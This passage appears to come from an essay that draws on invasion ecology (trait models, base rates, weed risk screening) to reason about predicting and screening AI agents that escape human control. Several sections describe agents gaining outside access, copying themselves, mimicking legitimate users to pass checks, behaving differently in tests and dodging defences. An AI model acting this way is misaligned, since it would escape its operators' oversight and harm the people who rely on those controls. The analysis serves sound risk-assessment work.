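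Kolar and Lodge then used the models to forecast which fish from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas would establish themselves in the Great Lakes if introduced. Ships had recently brought several species from that region to the lakes. Of 110 species from the region, 66 had enough data. The discriminant function predicted that 24 of them would establish themselves, and the tree predicted 36. The two lists shared 22 species. Kolar and Lodge expected 16 of these to spread quickly, and five of those to become a nuisance as well: the tyulka (a small relative of the herring), the Eurasian minnow, the Black Sea silverside, the European perch and the monkey goby.

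The list is difficult to check because each forecast applies only if the fish is introduced. If the tyulka never reaches the lakes, its absence is not evidence against the model and may only mean that ships now handle ballast water better. For a fair test, several species on the list would have to arrive, along with several that the models predicted would fail.

Kolar and Lodge doubted two of their forecasts. The models predicted that the black carp would fail to establish itself, and that the silver carp would establish itself but spread slowly and cause little trouble. Yet the silver carp had already spread fast through the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, where it leaps from the water and sometimes injures boaters. The silver carp forecast may have been wrong partly because the models were built for the lakes and not for large rivers. The silver carp's leaping and the black carp's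 specialised diet of molluscs were also unusual, and a statistical model cannot give the right weight to a trait that hardly any species in its data had.

### Combinations of traits in Germany

Both models add up the effects of separate traits. Küster, Kühn and colleagues tested whether success depends instead on how traits combine, in *Trait interactions help explain plant invasion success in the German flora* (2008). They studied 388 plant species that people had brought to Germany since 1500 and that now sustained themselves there. They measured each species' success by how many of Germany's 2,995 map squares, each about 130 square kilometres, it occurred in.

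They first tested 40 traits one at a time. Among the biological traits measurable in advance, the best explained 3.3 per cent of the variation in success. Some of Baker's traits were linked to success. For instance, plants better able to set seed alone were more widespread, but that trait explained only 2.2 per cent. The year in which a species first appeared in the wild explained 9.5 per cent, because earlier arrivals have had longer to spread. The number of vegetation types a plant occupied in Germany explained 14.9 per cent, but nobody could know that number before the plant had spread.

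Küster and colleagues then let the effect of one trait depend on another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. In a simple version, with L for the length of the flowering season and W equal to 1 for wind-pollinated plants and 0 for self-pollinated ones:

success = a + bL + cW + dLW

Lengthening the flowering season by one unit changes success by b for a self-pollinated plant and by b + d for a wind-pollinated one. If b is positive and d is negative and larger in magnitude, a longer season helps self-pollinated plants and hinders wind-pollinated ones. In the German data, self-pollinated plants that flowered for longer were somewhat more widespread, while wind-pollinated plants that did so were less widespread. A likely reason is that wind pollination works best when all the plants release their pollen together.

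The final model explained 23.3 per cent of the variation. Traits alone accounted for 15.6 points of this, nearly two-thirds of which came from interactions between traits. The other 7.7 points reflected how closely the plants were related, alone or in combination with traits. Including interactions improved on single traits, but the 23.3 per cent somewhat overstates the model's fit, because Küster and colleagues chose its terms and measured its fit on the same plants. The standard correction for the number of terms lowers the figure to 15.8 per cent. Journal of Ecology's *Editor's Choice* (2008) added that the successful trait combinations might be specific to the habitats studied.

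### Why the pine and fish models did better

The German result is not directly comparable with the others. It comes from predicting how widely each species has spread, which is harder than assigning species to one of two groups, as the earlier models did. The choice of species also helped the earlier models. Rejmánek and Richardson compared close relatives with similar histories, though across many regions. Kolar and Lodge studied only fish in one system of lakes and treated each stage of invasion separately. Küster and colleagues also studied a single region, but they compared hundreds of very different plants that had arrived at different times over five centuries.

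Comparing species with equal planting and an equal climate match is a good way to find out which traits matter, but it exaggerates how well those traits would predict success in a mixed group of arrivals. Suppose that success depends on three unrelated factors, with traits contributing 1 unit of variance, planting 4 units and climate match 4 units. Traits then explain one-ninth of the variation, or 11 per cent. Among species with equal planting and an equal climate match, traits explain all of the remaining variation, although their effect on each species is the same. Reviews across many groups of species have accordingly found few traits that help everywhere.

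The 1996 sample was also half invasive, whereas Richardson counts 21 invasive species among about 111 pines. A rule that works on an evenly split sample produces more false alarms where invaders are rare.

### The data a model of AI agents would need

Nobody has the records to build such a model for AI agents. The main requirements follow from the ecological studies.

| Kind of data | In the ecological models | For AI agents |
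|---|---|---|
| Outcome at each stage | Failed, established, spread quickly | Whether an agent gained outside access, obtained its own computing power and added further agents, and for how long |
| Traits before release | Seed mass, growth, tolerance of cold | Hardware needed, running cost, time needed to make a first working copy, behaviour in tests of power-seeking |
| Opportunity | Planting effort, years since arrival | Number and dates of releases, starting money and access |
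| Place | Climate, habitat | Security, identity checks, price of computing power |
| Ancestry | Family relationships | Shared base model, code and prompts |

Campbell and Mandrak (2017), in *Explaining failed invasions using functional traits*, point out that many studies of invaders leave out failed introductions for lack of data. In their work on Great Lakes fish, they used only failures in which people had deliberately stocked the species and the environment suited it, so that neither too few fish nor the wrong climate could explain the result. The equivalent for agents would be a record of those that reached open environments with enough money and access to keep running but still stopped. Incident reports mostly describe agents that somebody noticed, so an agent that runs out of credit after an hour may never be reported.

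Researchers would also have to measure traits without looking at the outcome. If they call an agent resilient because it has survived for a year, their finding that resilient agents survive will be circular. They could instead measure resilience before release, for example as the share of trials in which an agent resumes its work after someone deletes half its files. Power-seeking needs a similar measure, perhaps how much access an agent acquires beyond what a fixed set of tasks requires.

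Küster and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry because related plants resemble one another and so are not fully independent cases. Agents built on the same base model would raise the same problem. Suppose researchers had records of 200 agents, 50 on each of four base models, and differences between the base models accounted for half of the variation in success. By a standard formula for grouped data, these agents would be equivalent to 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 8, independent agents. That is far too few to estimate the effects of ten traits, let alone the 45 possible pairs among them. Researchers would need to add agents on other base models, because more agents on the same four would hardly increase that number.

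A pine's seed mass changes little in a century, but a developer can replace an agent's model overnight, and the agent may edit its own instructions. Each record of an agent's traits would therefore have to include the version and time. New versions may also have abilities that no earlier agent had, a difficulty Kolar and Lodge faced with the leaping carp.

Ecologists had their data because foresters, fish farmers and ships had moved species around for generations. Releasing agents to get similar data could cause the problem that the model is meant to help prevent. Researchers could instead run many different agents in a closed network of test machines, give each the same starting resources, and record every failure. The results would apply only to the defences and prices that the researchers built into that network, much as the fish model applies to the Great Lakes and not to the rivers that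 flow into them.

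## Why lists of invasive traits failed to generalise

Rejmánek and Richardson built their function for pines, and Kolar and Lodge built theirs for fish in one system of lakes. A rule that could guide expectations about AI agents would have to hold far more widely. Ecologists have looked for such rules by pooling many studies, and have found average differences between invaders and other species but few traits that help in every group and place.

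### Two ways of pooling the evidence

In 2008 Keith Hayes and Simon Barry pooled 49 studies that together tested 115 characteristics in seven groups: birds, fish, insects, mammals, plants, reptiles and amphibians, and shellfish. They looked for characteristics that were associated with success in several independent datasets and that no other study contradicted.

Three characteristics met this standard for establishment, each supported by at least four data sets: a good match between the new region's climate or habitat and the species' own, a history of invading elsewhere, and the number of individuals that arrived or were released. None of these is the kind of trait on Baker's list. Climate match depends on the place as much as on the species, the number released depends mostly on people, and a history of invasion is only a record of earlier success, as in the fish model.

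Biological traits predicted success less consistently. Several traits, mostly reproductive, were associated with success in plants, but none of them held in any group of animals. Only climate match was associated across groups with the size of the range a species goes on to occupy, and no group had two independent datasets to confirm it. Hayes and Barry warned that shared ancestry, time since arrival and numbers released could distort such results, and suggested studying particular groups at particular sites.

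There was good reason to insist on repeated findings. If none of the 115 characteristics had any effect and researchers tested each one once at the 5 per cent significance level, about six would still appear to matter. Requiring a significant effect in the same direction in two independent data sets would reduce the expected number of false findings to about 0.14.

Two years later, van Kleunen, Weber and Fischer (2010), in *A meta-analysis of trait differences between invasive and non-invasive plant species*, reported a more hopeful result for plants. They combined 117 studies covering 125 invasive and 196 non-invasive species, which researchers had measured in gardens, in greenhouses or at field sites where both kinds grew. For each pair of species, they calculated a standardised difference:

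d = J × (invasive mean − non-invasive mean) / S

S is the standard deviation among the measured plants, and J is a correction for small samples. If ten plants of an invader average 60 centimetres, ten plants of a native average 50, and S is 20, then J is 0.96 and d is 0.48.

The average d was above zero for all six kinds of trait: physiology (such as photosynthesis), leaf area, the share of growth going into shoots, growth rate, size, and fitness (such as seed production). These results are not fully independent, because plants with efficient leaves tend to grow faster, end up larger and make more seed.

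Both findings can be right, because an average difference can be real and still be of little use for predicting what a particular species will do. The differences varied from pair to pair by more than chance would explain. Suppose the true values of d have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. With 83 pairs, as van Kleunen and colleagues had for size, the standard error of the average would be about 0.11, so the average would be clearly above zero. Yet the invader would be the smaller plant in about 31 per cent of pairs.

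The methods also differ in how easily they detect a modest effect. Suppose invaders exceed other species on a trait by half a standard deviation, and each study compares 20 species of each kind. A single study will find a significant difference only about a third of the time, and two studies will both find it about one time in nine. A reviewer who counts significant results may therefore judge a useful trait unreliable, whereas a meta-analysis combines the small differences across studies. The meta-analysis covered only plants, so it does not test Hayes and Barry's finding that plant traits don't carry over to animals.

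The argument about AI agents includes claims about both averages and individual cases. The premise that power-seeking agents leave more descendants in most environments is about averages, and the plant meta-analysis shows that such claims can hold across many species and conditions. But a regulator who wants to block dangerous agents and leave harmless ones alone needs to predict which particular agents will spread, and ecology's record on predictions of that kind is much weaker.

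### What the better models leave unexplained

In *A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability but Pronounced Variability*, Klonner, Fischer and colleagues (2016) examined 1,402 non-woody plants native to Austria to find what distinguished the 305 that had become invasive elsewhere in the world. Their best model explained about 46 per cent of the variation in the outcome.

Much of the 46 per cent that the model explained came from where the plants grow in Austria. Growing at low altitude explained 29 per cent on its own, and growing on farmland or waste ground explained 13 per cent, while maximum height explained less than 5 per cent. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. Lowland plants may be better suited to the places where people bring them, or people may carry them more often because more people live and trade where they grow. The model could not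 separate these explanations, so the 46 per cent overstates what a plant's biology can predict.

Klonner and colleagues also tested whether invaders resemble one another. They placed every species in a space with one dimension for each trait, then measured how much of the space the 305 invaders filled and how far they lay on average from its centre. They compared the results with those for 1,000 random samples of 305 species from the whole list. The invaders were more varied than the random samples on both measures, even when the comparison used only the traits that had helped to identify invaders. If invading took a particular set of traits, the invaders would have clustered together. Klonner and colleagues concluded that different traits probably help species invade in different places.

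Researchers disagree about traits partly because they define "invasive" differently. They can grade an invader by its abundance, its geographical range, the variety of environments it occupies or how fast it spreads. Across 112 studies that compared invasive with non-invasive plants, researchers used all 15 possible combinations of these four measures, including each measure alone. About a fifth relied on abundance alone, and a quarter did not use it.

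The choice matters because the traits differ from one measure to another. Nunez-Mir, Bradley and Guo, in *Decoupling the dimensions of plant invasion success reveals divergent trait syndromes*, studied 16 traits in 622 invasive plants of the United States. They measured habitat breadth as the number of ecological regions a plant occupied out of 86, range size as the number of map hexagons out of 5,117, and local abundance as how often it reached high cover where it occurred. Measured traits and time since arrival together explained these shares of the variation:

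| Measure of success | All plants | Herbaceous plants | Woody plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat breadth | 35% | 25% | 52% |
| Range size | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Local abundance | 21% | 19% | 34% |

Plants that can live high in the mountains occupied more regions and larger ranges but tended to be less abundant locally. Among herbaceous plants, tall ones with large leaves and seeds were more abundant where they grew. Woody plants did not show that pattern clearly, and the abundant ones tended to tolerate warm climates and dry, alkaline soil. Earlier studies had linked a small genome to invasiveness in general, but here it was associated only with larger ranges, and only in vines. Nunez-Mir and colleagues had complete measurements for just 231 of the species and estimated many of the missing values from related plants, though the main patterns held among those 231. Every plant in the study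 was already an invader, so the results describe differences in success among invaders and cannot show what separates them from plants that failed to invade.

"Successful" is just as ambiguous for AI agents. One agent might start 10,000 copies on a single cloud account, and another might keep one copy running at each of 500 companies. The first has more copies, but the cloud provider can remove them all in minutes. The second has to cope with 500 different sets of defences, and removing it takes 500 separate efforts. An agent that grabs as much computing power as it can might do well if success is measured by the number of copies and badly if it is measured by the number of companies, so anyone claiming that power-seeking agents succeed has to specify the measure.

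### Traits that help at one stage and hurt at another

The Proteaceae are a family of shrubs and trees, mostly from the Southern Hemisphere, that includes proteas, banksias and macadamias. In *Different Traits Determine Introduction, Naturalization and Invasion Success In Woody Plants*, Moodley, Geerts and colleagues (2013) found that people had moved at least 402 of the family's 1,674 species to new regions. Of those, 58 had established themselves without becoming invasive and 8 had become invasive.

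Species with large seeds were more likely to establish themselves, but among established species, those with small seeds were more likely to become invasive. Large seeds give seedlings more food, while small seeds generally travel farther. Fire response showed a similar reversal: plants that resprout after burning were more likely to establish themselves, while plants that regrow from seed were more likely to become invasive. The findings about invasion are uncertain because there were only eight invasive species, and seed size contributed only about 8 per cent of the explanatory power of each model.

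A reversal like this can hide a trait's effects completely. Suppose 20 per cent of large-seeded species establish themselves and 5 per cent of those become invasive, while 10 per cent of small-seeded species establish themselves and 10 per cent of those become invasive. In both groups, 1 per cent of introduced species become invasive. A study that compared only introduced species with invaders would show no effect of seed size, even though large seeds double the chance of establishment and halve the chance that an established species becomes invasive.

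Self-fertilisation, one of the traits on Baker's list, may be another case. Klonner and colleagues found that it did not affect which Austrian plants became invasive. They suggest that it helps mainly while a population is small, but their data covered only the last stage of invasion.

Some traits do help at every stage of an invasion. Around the world, people were more likely to introduce mammal species with a high reproductive output. Among the species they introduced, those with a high output were also more successful at establishing themselves and spreading.

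Traits that depend on hardware probably also help AI agents at one stage and hinder them at another. A large model may be better at breaking into a well-defended system, but it needs specialised chips, so few of the machines it reaches can run a copy. A small model could run on millions of ordinary computers but might never get out of a sandbox. Behaviour is more flexible. A pine can't switch from heavy seeds to light ones after its first decade, but an agent could use little computing power until it had several independent accounts and then start copying itself quickly.

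General problem-solving ability might help agents at every stage, as high reproductive output does in mammals, because it could be useful for gaining access, earning money and setting up copies. If so, the reversals that made many plant traits unreliable predictors would matter less for capable agents. Power-seeking is less likely to help at every stage, because seeking extra access can get an agent noticed while it still depends on a single account, even if that access would help it grow later.

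### The receiving community

A newcomer's success also depends on the species already living in a place, and ecologists have two opposed ideas about how. According to *environmental filtering*, newcomers should resemble the natives, because a habitat admits only species that can cope with its conditions. According to *limiting similarity*, they should differ from the natives, because similar species compete for the same resources.

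Divíšek, Chytrý and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity of introduced plant species to native ones facilitates naturalization*, found some support for both, at different stages. They used records from 24,935 vegetation plots in the Czech Republic, covering 1,438 native species, 261 introduced species that had established but were not invasive, and 50 invasive species. They compared the plants' height, seed weight and leaf area relative to leaf mass within each of six habitats. The non-invasive introduced species were close to the average native plant, while the invasive species were nearer the edge of each habitat's range of traits, mainly because they were on average 1.2 metres taller than the natives.

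The finding about height is better supported than the general pattern. After Divíšek and colleagues accounted for how closely the species were related, invaders were still significantly taller in five of the six habitats, but their overall distance from the average native was no longer statistically significant in any habitat.

If invaders succeed by being different from their neighbours, no fixed trait value can identify them. A plant one metre tall is taller than most plants in a meadow but much shorter than the trees in a forest. The review *Invasions* found that the search for good invaders' traits was giving idiosyncratic results, so it recommended combining information about introduced plants with information about the communities and habitats they enter. In the plant meta-analysis, invaders' advantages in growth rate and physiology also depended on region, and were larger in tropical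 and subtropical regions than in temperate ones.

For an AI agent, the receiving community is the software, people and other agents already using a network. The agent has to resemble legitimate users closely enough to pass login checks, much as a species has to resemble residents to pass environmental filtering. To spread further, it may need something the existing users lack, such as a way of earning money that no other agent uses yet. As more agents copy that method, prices fall and the advantage shrinks. An aggressive agent's success could likewise depend on how many aggressive agents are already there, because owners who have been attacked once tend to watch more closely for the next attack.

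However, the internet is more uniform than the earth's habitats. A few operating systems and cloud providers account for most of it, so a method that works on one machine may work on millions of others the same day. Differences between places should therefore limit agents less than they limit plants. Change over time could offset this, because the same uniformity lets one software update close a weakness everywhere at once.

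### The choice of comparison group

The conclusions a study of invasive traits can support depend on which species it compares invaders with, and in which region. In *Are invaders different?* (2010), Van Kleunen, Dawson and colleagues point out that researchers compare invaders either with native species or with introduced species that did not invade, in either the invaders' original region or the new one.

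Comparing invasive species with natives shows what lets a newcomer outgrow its neighbours, but a border inspector needs to know which newcomers will become invasive. That requires comparing invasive species with introduced species that did not become invasive. Only six of the 117 studies in the plant meta-analysis did this, while the other 111 compared invaders with natives. In those six, invaders had a clear advantage only in size and fitness. A direct test found no significant difference between the two kinds of comparison, but with only six studies in one group, it was unlikely to detect one.

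Natives can also be a poor control because some of them are invaders elsewhere. When van Kleunen and colleagues looked only at comparisons with such natives, none of the six average differences was reliably above zero. Two successful species may have similar traits even though only one is a newcomer where researchers study them.

Another problem is that invaders measured in their new region may have changed since they arrived. Jelbert, Stott and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *Invasiveness of plants is predicted by size and fecundity* by measuring wild plants in their native range. They compared species that had become invasive elsewhere with relatives that people had also exported but that had not invaded, and found that size and fecundity predicted invasiveness. Because people had exported both groups, the difference is less likely to reflect which plants they chose to export.

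The same mistakes are easy to make with AI agents. An investigator might compare agents that have lasted outside their operators' control with ordinary business assistants, and find that the lasting agents are more willing to ignore restrictions. That willingness might explain how they got out, but not why they lasted, since agents that got out and soon stopped running may have been just as willing. An agent that has survived for six months will also have accumulated notes and code, so some of its unusual features may be results of its survival rather than causes of it.

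AI researchers have an advantage over ecologists here. If the developer has kept the version it first released, researchers can run it beside the surviving agent and see what has changed. They can also run the original versions of agents that failed, if anyone knows which agents those were.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Zenni and Nuñez (2012), in *The elephant in the room*, found that ecologists often ignore failed introductions or report them only as anecdotes. They examined populations that failed to invade even though the same species had invaded elsewhere. Recurring explanations included too few arrivals, unsuitable physical conditions, resistance from resident species, a lack of suitable genetic variation and the loss of partner species that the plant or animal relied on at home. A list of species traits cannot predict these failures, because the species is the same in both places.

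Leaving out failures can also make a trait seem to help when it doesn't. Suppose a fifth of the world's plants have showy flowers, but gardeners prefer them, so 800 of 1,000 introduced species are showy. If 5 per cent of each kind establish themselves, the result is 40 showy species and 10 plain ones. Someone who compares these 50 successes with the world's flora will find showy flowers four times as common among them, and may conclude that showy flowers help a plant to establish itself. Including the failures would show that both kinds succeeded at the same rate. Diez, Williams and colleagues (2009), in *Learning from failures*, used lists that included failures for New Zealand and Australia, and found that some groups of plants really were better at establishing themselves in both countries.

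Records of AI agents will have this gap too, because people release some kinds of agent far more often than others. The records may also omit some survivors, since investigators can easily overlook an agent that does no damage, whereas a hillside covered in pines is hard to miss. Suppose 100 power-seeking agents and 100 modest ones survive, and investigators notice 60 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Power-seeking agents would then make up 86 per cent of the known survivors, although equal numbers of each kind survived. Anyone relying on incident reports alone could therefore think the argument about selection was confirmed when it is false.

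Failures missing from the data are easier to recover for agents than for plants. A seed that dies in a ditch leaves no trace, but an agent that runs out of money usually leaves a closed account, a payment record and a log of its requests. Cloud companies and AI developers hold most of these records and could pool them without releasing any new agents.

### Whether agents are easier to predict than species

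An AI researcher can copy an agent exactly, change one instruction and run both versions many times, whereas an ecologist can't make two pines that differ only in seed mass. Suppose 30 of 1,000 copies manage to keep themselves running in a test network, and 60 of 1,000 do so after someone adds an instruction to acquire spare computing power. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and since nothing else changed, the instruction is almost certainly the cause. This kind of experiment avoids the confusion between traits, ancestry and numbers released that troubled Hayes and Barry. A researcher could repeat it under many different defences to find out whether the trait helps under most of them.

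Researchers can also read an agent's instructions, code and stored memory before its release. The model's weights are much harder to interpret, so researchers cannot predict from them what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, but they can put it in that situation and watch. The main weakness of such tests, which studies of plants do not share, is that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

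Agents are also harder to predict than species because an agent can edit its own instructions and its developer can replace its model. A test made at release therefore soon goes out of date. A history of invading elsewhere, one of ecologists' few reliable predictors, also goes out of date, because the version now running may not be the one with that history.

The environment also changes quickly, whereas the soils and climates in which pines succeeded or failed changed slowly. Suppose an agent depends on a set of security weaknesses and unclaimed ways to earn money, and a tenth of those remaining disappear each month. After a year, 28 per cent are left. Researchers would have to gather their data, fit a model and use it within a few months, which leaves little time to observe rare successes.

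Publishing a prediction can also change the outcome. If researchers report that surviving agents rent computing power through a certain kind of account, providers will check those accounts more carefully, and the finding will no longer predict which agents survive. Border inspectors respond to lists of weeds in the same way, but agents, unlike weeds, may also read the finding and switch to other accounts.

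Short-term forecasts about a particular agent should therefore be more reliable than ecologists' forecasts for a new species, provided they specify the version, the network and the date. A general list of the traits of successful agents is likely to fare worse than Baker's list did, because the defences agents face keep changing, while plants on ploughed fields face much the same problems as they did in 1965. Power-seeking could still be an exception if it helped under nearly all defences, old and new. Paired experiments like those described above could show whether it helps under the defences that researchers can reproduce.

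## Why rare invaders are hard to pick out in advance

The rarity of invaders is another reason why a trait that helps species invade can be a poor guide to which ones will. When the *base rate* (the share of introduced species that become invasive) is low, most of the species that a test picks out will be harmless, even if the test did well in trials.

### The tens rule

The best-known estimate of the base rate comes from the ecologist Mark Williamson. Under his *tens rule*, about a tenth of the species that people bring into a country get into the wild, a tenth of those establish themselves, and a tenth of the established species become pests. That is about one pest per 1,000 imported species. Williamson allowed 5 to 20 per cent at each step, so the overall rate could be anywhere from one in 8,000 to one in 125.

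Later tests mostly found higher rates than the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. People had introduced about 5 per cent of these species to the other continent. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread, so roughly a quarter of introduced vertebrates became invasive, compared with 1 per cent under the tens rule.

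In *Tens Rule*, Jeschke and Pyšek (2018) combined 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the rule. On average, 51 per cent of vertebrates, 24 per cent of plants and 23 per cent of invertebrates passed each stage. About 16 per cent of introduced species, and 6 per cent of introduced plants, did significant harm, though few studies had measured this. They proposed rates of 50 per cent per stage for vertebrates and 25 per cent for other organisms, but acknowledged that these figures, like Williamson's, have no theoretical basis.

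The share of established plants that become harmful invaders varies by place. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, found that it ranged from 7.2 to 33.8 per cent in well-studied environments. It averaged 17 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for continents, and was higher on islands than on mainlands. A larger region has more climates and habitats that might suit a species, and a longer period usually brings more introductions. If each introduction has a 10 per cent chance of success, a species that people introduce five times has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^5). A rate per species can therefore be much higher than a rate per introduction.

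Unrecorded failures probably make the measured rates too high as well, as Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff argued in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (2012). If 10 of 100 introduced birds establish themselves but observers record only 15 of the 90 failures, the success rate appears to be 40 per cent (10 of 25) instead of 10 per cent.

The share of established species that become pests also depends on how a pest is defined. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, reports that about half of Australia's 2,200 established foreign plants were on some list of weeds, but that governments had declared only about 220, or 10 per cent, noxious.

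### What a low base rate does to a good test

Suppose a test flags 85 per cent of the plants that would become pests and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. If 20 of 1,000 proposed plant imports would become pests, the test would flag 17 of them and 147 harmless plants, so only about 10 per cent of its flags would be right. If 500 would become pests, it would flag 425 of them and 75 harmless plants, and 85 per cent of its flags would be right.

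The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of pests for each harmless plant:

odds after a flag = odds before the test × (share of pests flagged / share of others flagged)

A positive result on this test multiplies the odds that a plant is a pest by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, whatever the base rate. Among 20 pests and 980 harmless plants, the test would flag 17 pests and 147 harmless plants.

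Some ecologists had reported high accuracy for tests that predict which plants will become weeds, while others, such as Mick Crawley, called predicting invasions futile. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, argues that both sides can be right. The trials often used collections with an unnaturally large share of known weeds, whereas most plants that reach a border inspector are thought to be harmless.

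Lonsdale also describes flaws that can make a test look better than it is. Sometimes the same people both decide which species count as weeds and answer the test's questions. Researchers may drop species they lack information about, and these are often the hardest for an inspector to judge. They may also measure invaders in the region they invaded, although an inspector would have to judge a plant by how it grows in its native region.

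### The Australian weed risk assessment

Australia screens plant imports with 49 questions about where a plant grows, its undesirable features, its biology and its ecology. Plants that score below 1 are accepted, those that score above 6 are rejected, and the rest need further evaluation, according to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*. In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (2008), Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues compared the system's results in six regions. In a talk the same year, *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, Gordon reported that on average it correctly rejected 90 per cent of major invaders and correctly accepted 70 per cent of non-invaders. A second round of questions reduced the share of plants needing further evaluation from 27 to 10 per cent.

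If 20 of 1,000 plants were pests, a base rate of 2 per cent, a system with these averages would reject 18 of the pests and reject or delay 294 of the 980 harmless plants. Only about 6 per cent of the plants it rejected or delayed would be pests.

In a 1999 thesis, Smith concluded that Australia's plant-screening system did not reliably predict weeds once the base rate was taken into account, and that the country would ban far more harmless plants than it expected. Smith cited an estimate that only 0.23 per cent of the plant species imported into Australia had become weeds. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung later converted the system's scores into probabilities, correcting for the overrepresentation of weeds among the plants used to develop it. In *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, they found that these probabilities depended heavily on the assumed base rate.

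### When a false alarm is worth the cost

In *When to ignore advice* (1999), Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune used decision theory, which compares the expected costs of different choices. Lonsdale explains that the right choice depends on how much a pest would cost compared with losing a potentially useful plant.

Let p be the probability that a flagged plant is a pest, L the net loss if a pest gets in, and B the benefit lost by excluding a harmless plant. Excluding the flagged plant is the better choice when

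pL > (1 − p)B, or L/B > (1 − p)/p

In the example with 17 pests among 164 flagged plants, acting on the flags is worthwhile only if a pest costs more than 147/17, or about 8.6, times what a harmless plant is worth. If a harmless plant is worth $1 million and a pest costs $5 million, acting on the flags prevents $85 million of losses but gives up $147 million of benefits, so it is better to ignore them. If a pest costs $20 million, acting on the flags prevents $340 million of losses and gives up the same $147 million, so it is better to act on them even though about nine in ten are false alarms.

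The 836 plants that the test does not flag include 3 pests. If a pest does more than about 278 (833/3) times as much harm as a harmless plant does good, excluding every plant is better than using the test. The test is therefore useful only when the ratio of harm to benefit is between 8.6 and 278.

The lower threshold changes greatly with the base rate. The table shows the same test, which flags 85 per cent of pests and 15 per cent of other plants, at several base rates.

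| Base rate | Where the rate comes from | Flags that are right | Ratio L/B above which it pays to exclude flagged plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | Plants imported into Australia, cited by Smith | 1.3% | 77 |
| 2% | The example above | 10% | 8.6 |
| 6% | Introduced plants that did harm, from Jeschke and Pyšek | 27% | 2.8 |
| 13% | Pasture plants brought to northern Australia, cited by Smith | 46% | 1.2 |
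| 50% | A trial with equal numbers of pests and harmless plants | 85% | 0.2 |

Philip Hulme argued in *Weed risk assessment* (2012) that systems for predicting which plants will become weeds are usually not accurate enough, given how few plants do, even after allowing for costs and benefits. He added that experts' judgements are prone to bias and that the harm weeds cause is difficult to measure objectively.

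Economic studies have been more favourable to screening. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017) estimated that the loss from an invasive plant is about 23 times the trade benefit of importing a plant, so it is worth rejecting any plant with more than about a 4 per cent chance of becoming a weed. Its statistical model identified only 59 per cent of weeds and wrongly flagged 23 per cent of other plants, but using it still gave an estimated net benefit of $100,000 to $140,000 per species. If 2 per cent of the plants screened were weeds, only about 5 per cent of those flagged would be weeds, which is still just above the 4 per cent cut-off.

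Other estimates also find that screening has a net economic benefit. According to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*, screening imported reptiles and amphibians would bring the United States a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an analysis in which the Australian system became profitable within a decade and would save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. Hulme himself later joined 25 other researchers in defending these systems against a different critique, in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*.

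These results don't fully answer Hulme's objection, because both the base rate and the losses are uncertain. With a loss ratio of 23, the test in the table is worth using at a base rate of 2 per cent but not at 0.23 per cent. The American analysis also called for better estimates of the losses from invasions.

The value of the excluded plants matters as well. Smith cites a study of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia for pasture. Thirteen per cent became weeds, and fewer than 1 per cent proved useful without causing weed problems. Excluding a typical plant from that group would have sacrificed little value, although a few very valuable plants could raise the average.

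In other cases, false alarms cause serious problems. Governments sometimes release insects or other organisms to control weeds, after testing whether they would attack other plants. *Using problem formulation for fit-for-purpose pre-market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* reports that many organisms released decades ago still work safely but would not have passed today's requirements. It also warns that people may release organisms without permission if they see the approval process as an obstacle.

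### Screening AI agents before release

Nobody knows the base rate at which AI agents that reach open environments establish themselves outside human control. No agent is known to have done so, but this puts an upper limit on the rate only if somebody has counted the attempts. If 1,000 similar agents had reached open environments and all had failed, the base rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 would fail (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). This limit would not apply to more capable agents released later, and it assumes that somebody would have noticed a success.

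Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one case. Customers may start the same version of an agent a million times, with different instructions and tools. As with species, the chance that at least one copy establishes itself can be much higher than the chance that any particular copy does. Cuthbert, Bodey and colleagues, in *Harnessing traits to predict economic impacts from biological invasions*, criticise trait-based frameworks for neglecting differences between populations of one species. Similarly, testing a model with one set of tools could miss what it does with another.

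In a hypothetical group of 10,000 agents, 10 would establish themselves if released. If developers used a test for power-seeking that flags 85 per cent of those 10 and 15 per cent of the others, it would flag about 1,500 agents, of which only 8 or 9 would establish themselves. Holding back all the flagged agents would still be worthwhile if the damage from one established agent were more than about 176 times the cost of holding back a harmless one. If holding one back costs $100,000, the damage would have to exceed about $18 million.

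It is unknown whether an average established agent would do that much damage, and the average may depend mostly on a few extreme cases. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a single invasive species can be devastating, as with the fungus that threatens amphibians around the world. A low share of harmful invaders therefore does not show that screening is unnecessary.

Developers could also keep a flagged agent but withhold its access to payments or cloud accounts, or test it again. Smith warned that further evaluation of plants could be slow, costly and, if done in Australia, hazardous, but software is usually easier to retest in a closed network. If 20 of 1,000 agents would establish themselves and developers gave the 164 flagged agents a second, equally accurate test, about 36 would fail both. Some 40 per cent of these would be future invaders, up from 10 per cent after one test, but the two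 tests would miss 5 or 6 invaders instead of 3. The improvement depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first, since repeating the same test would mostly flag the same harmless agents.

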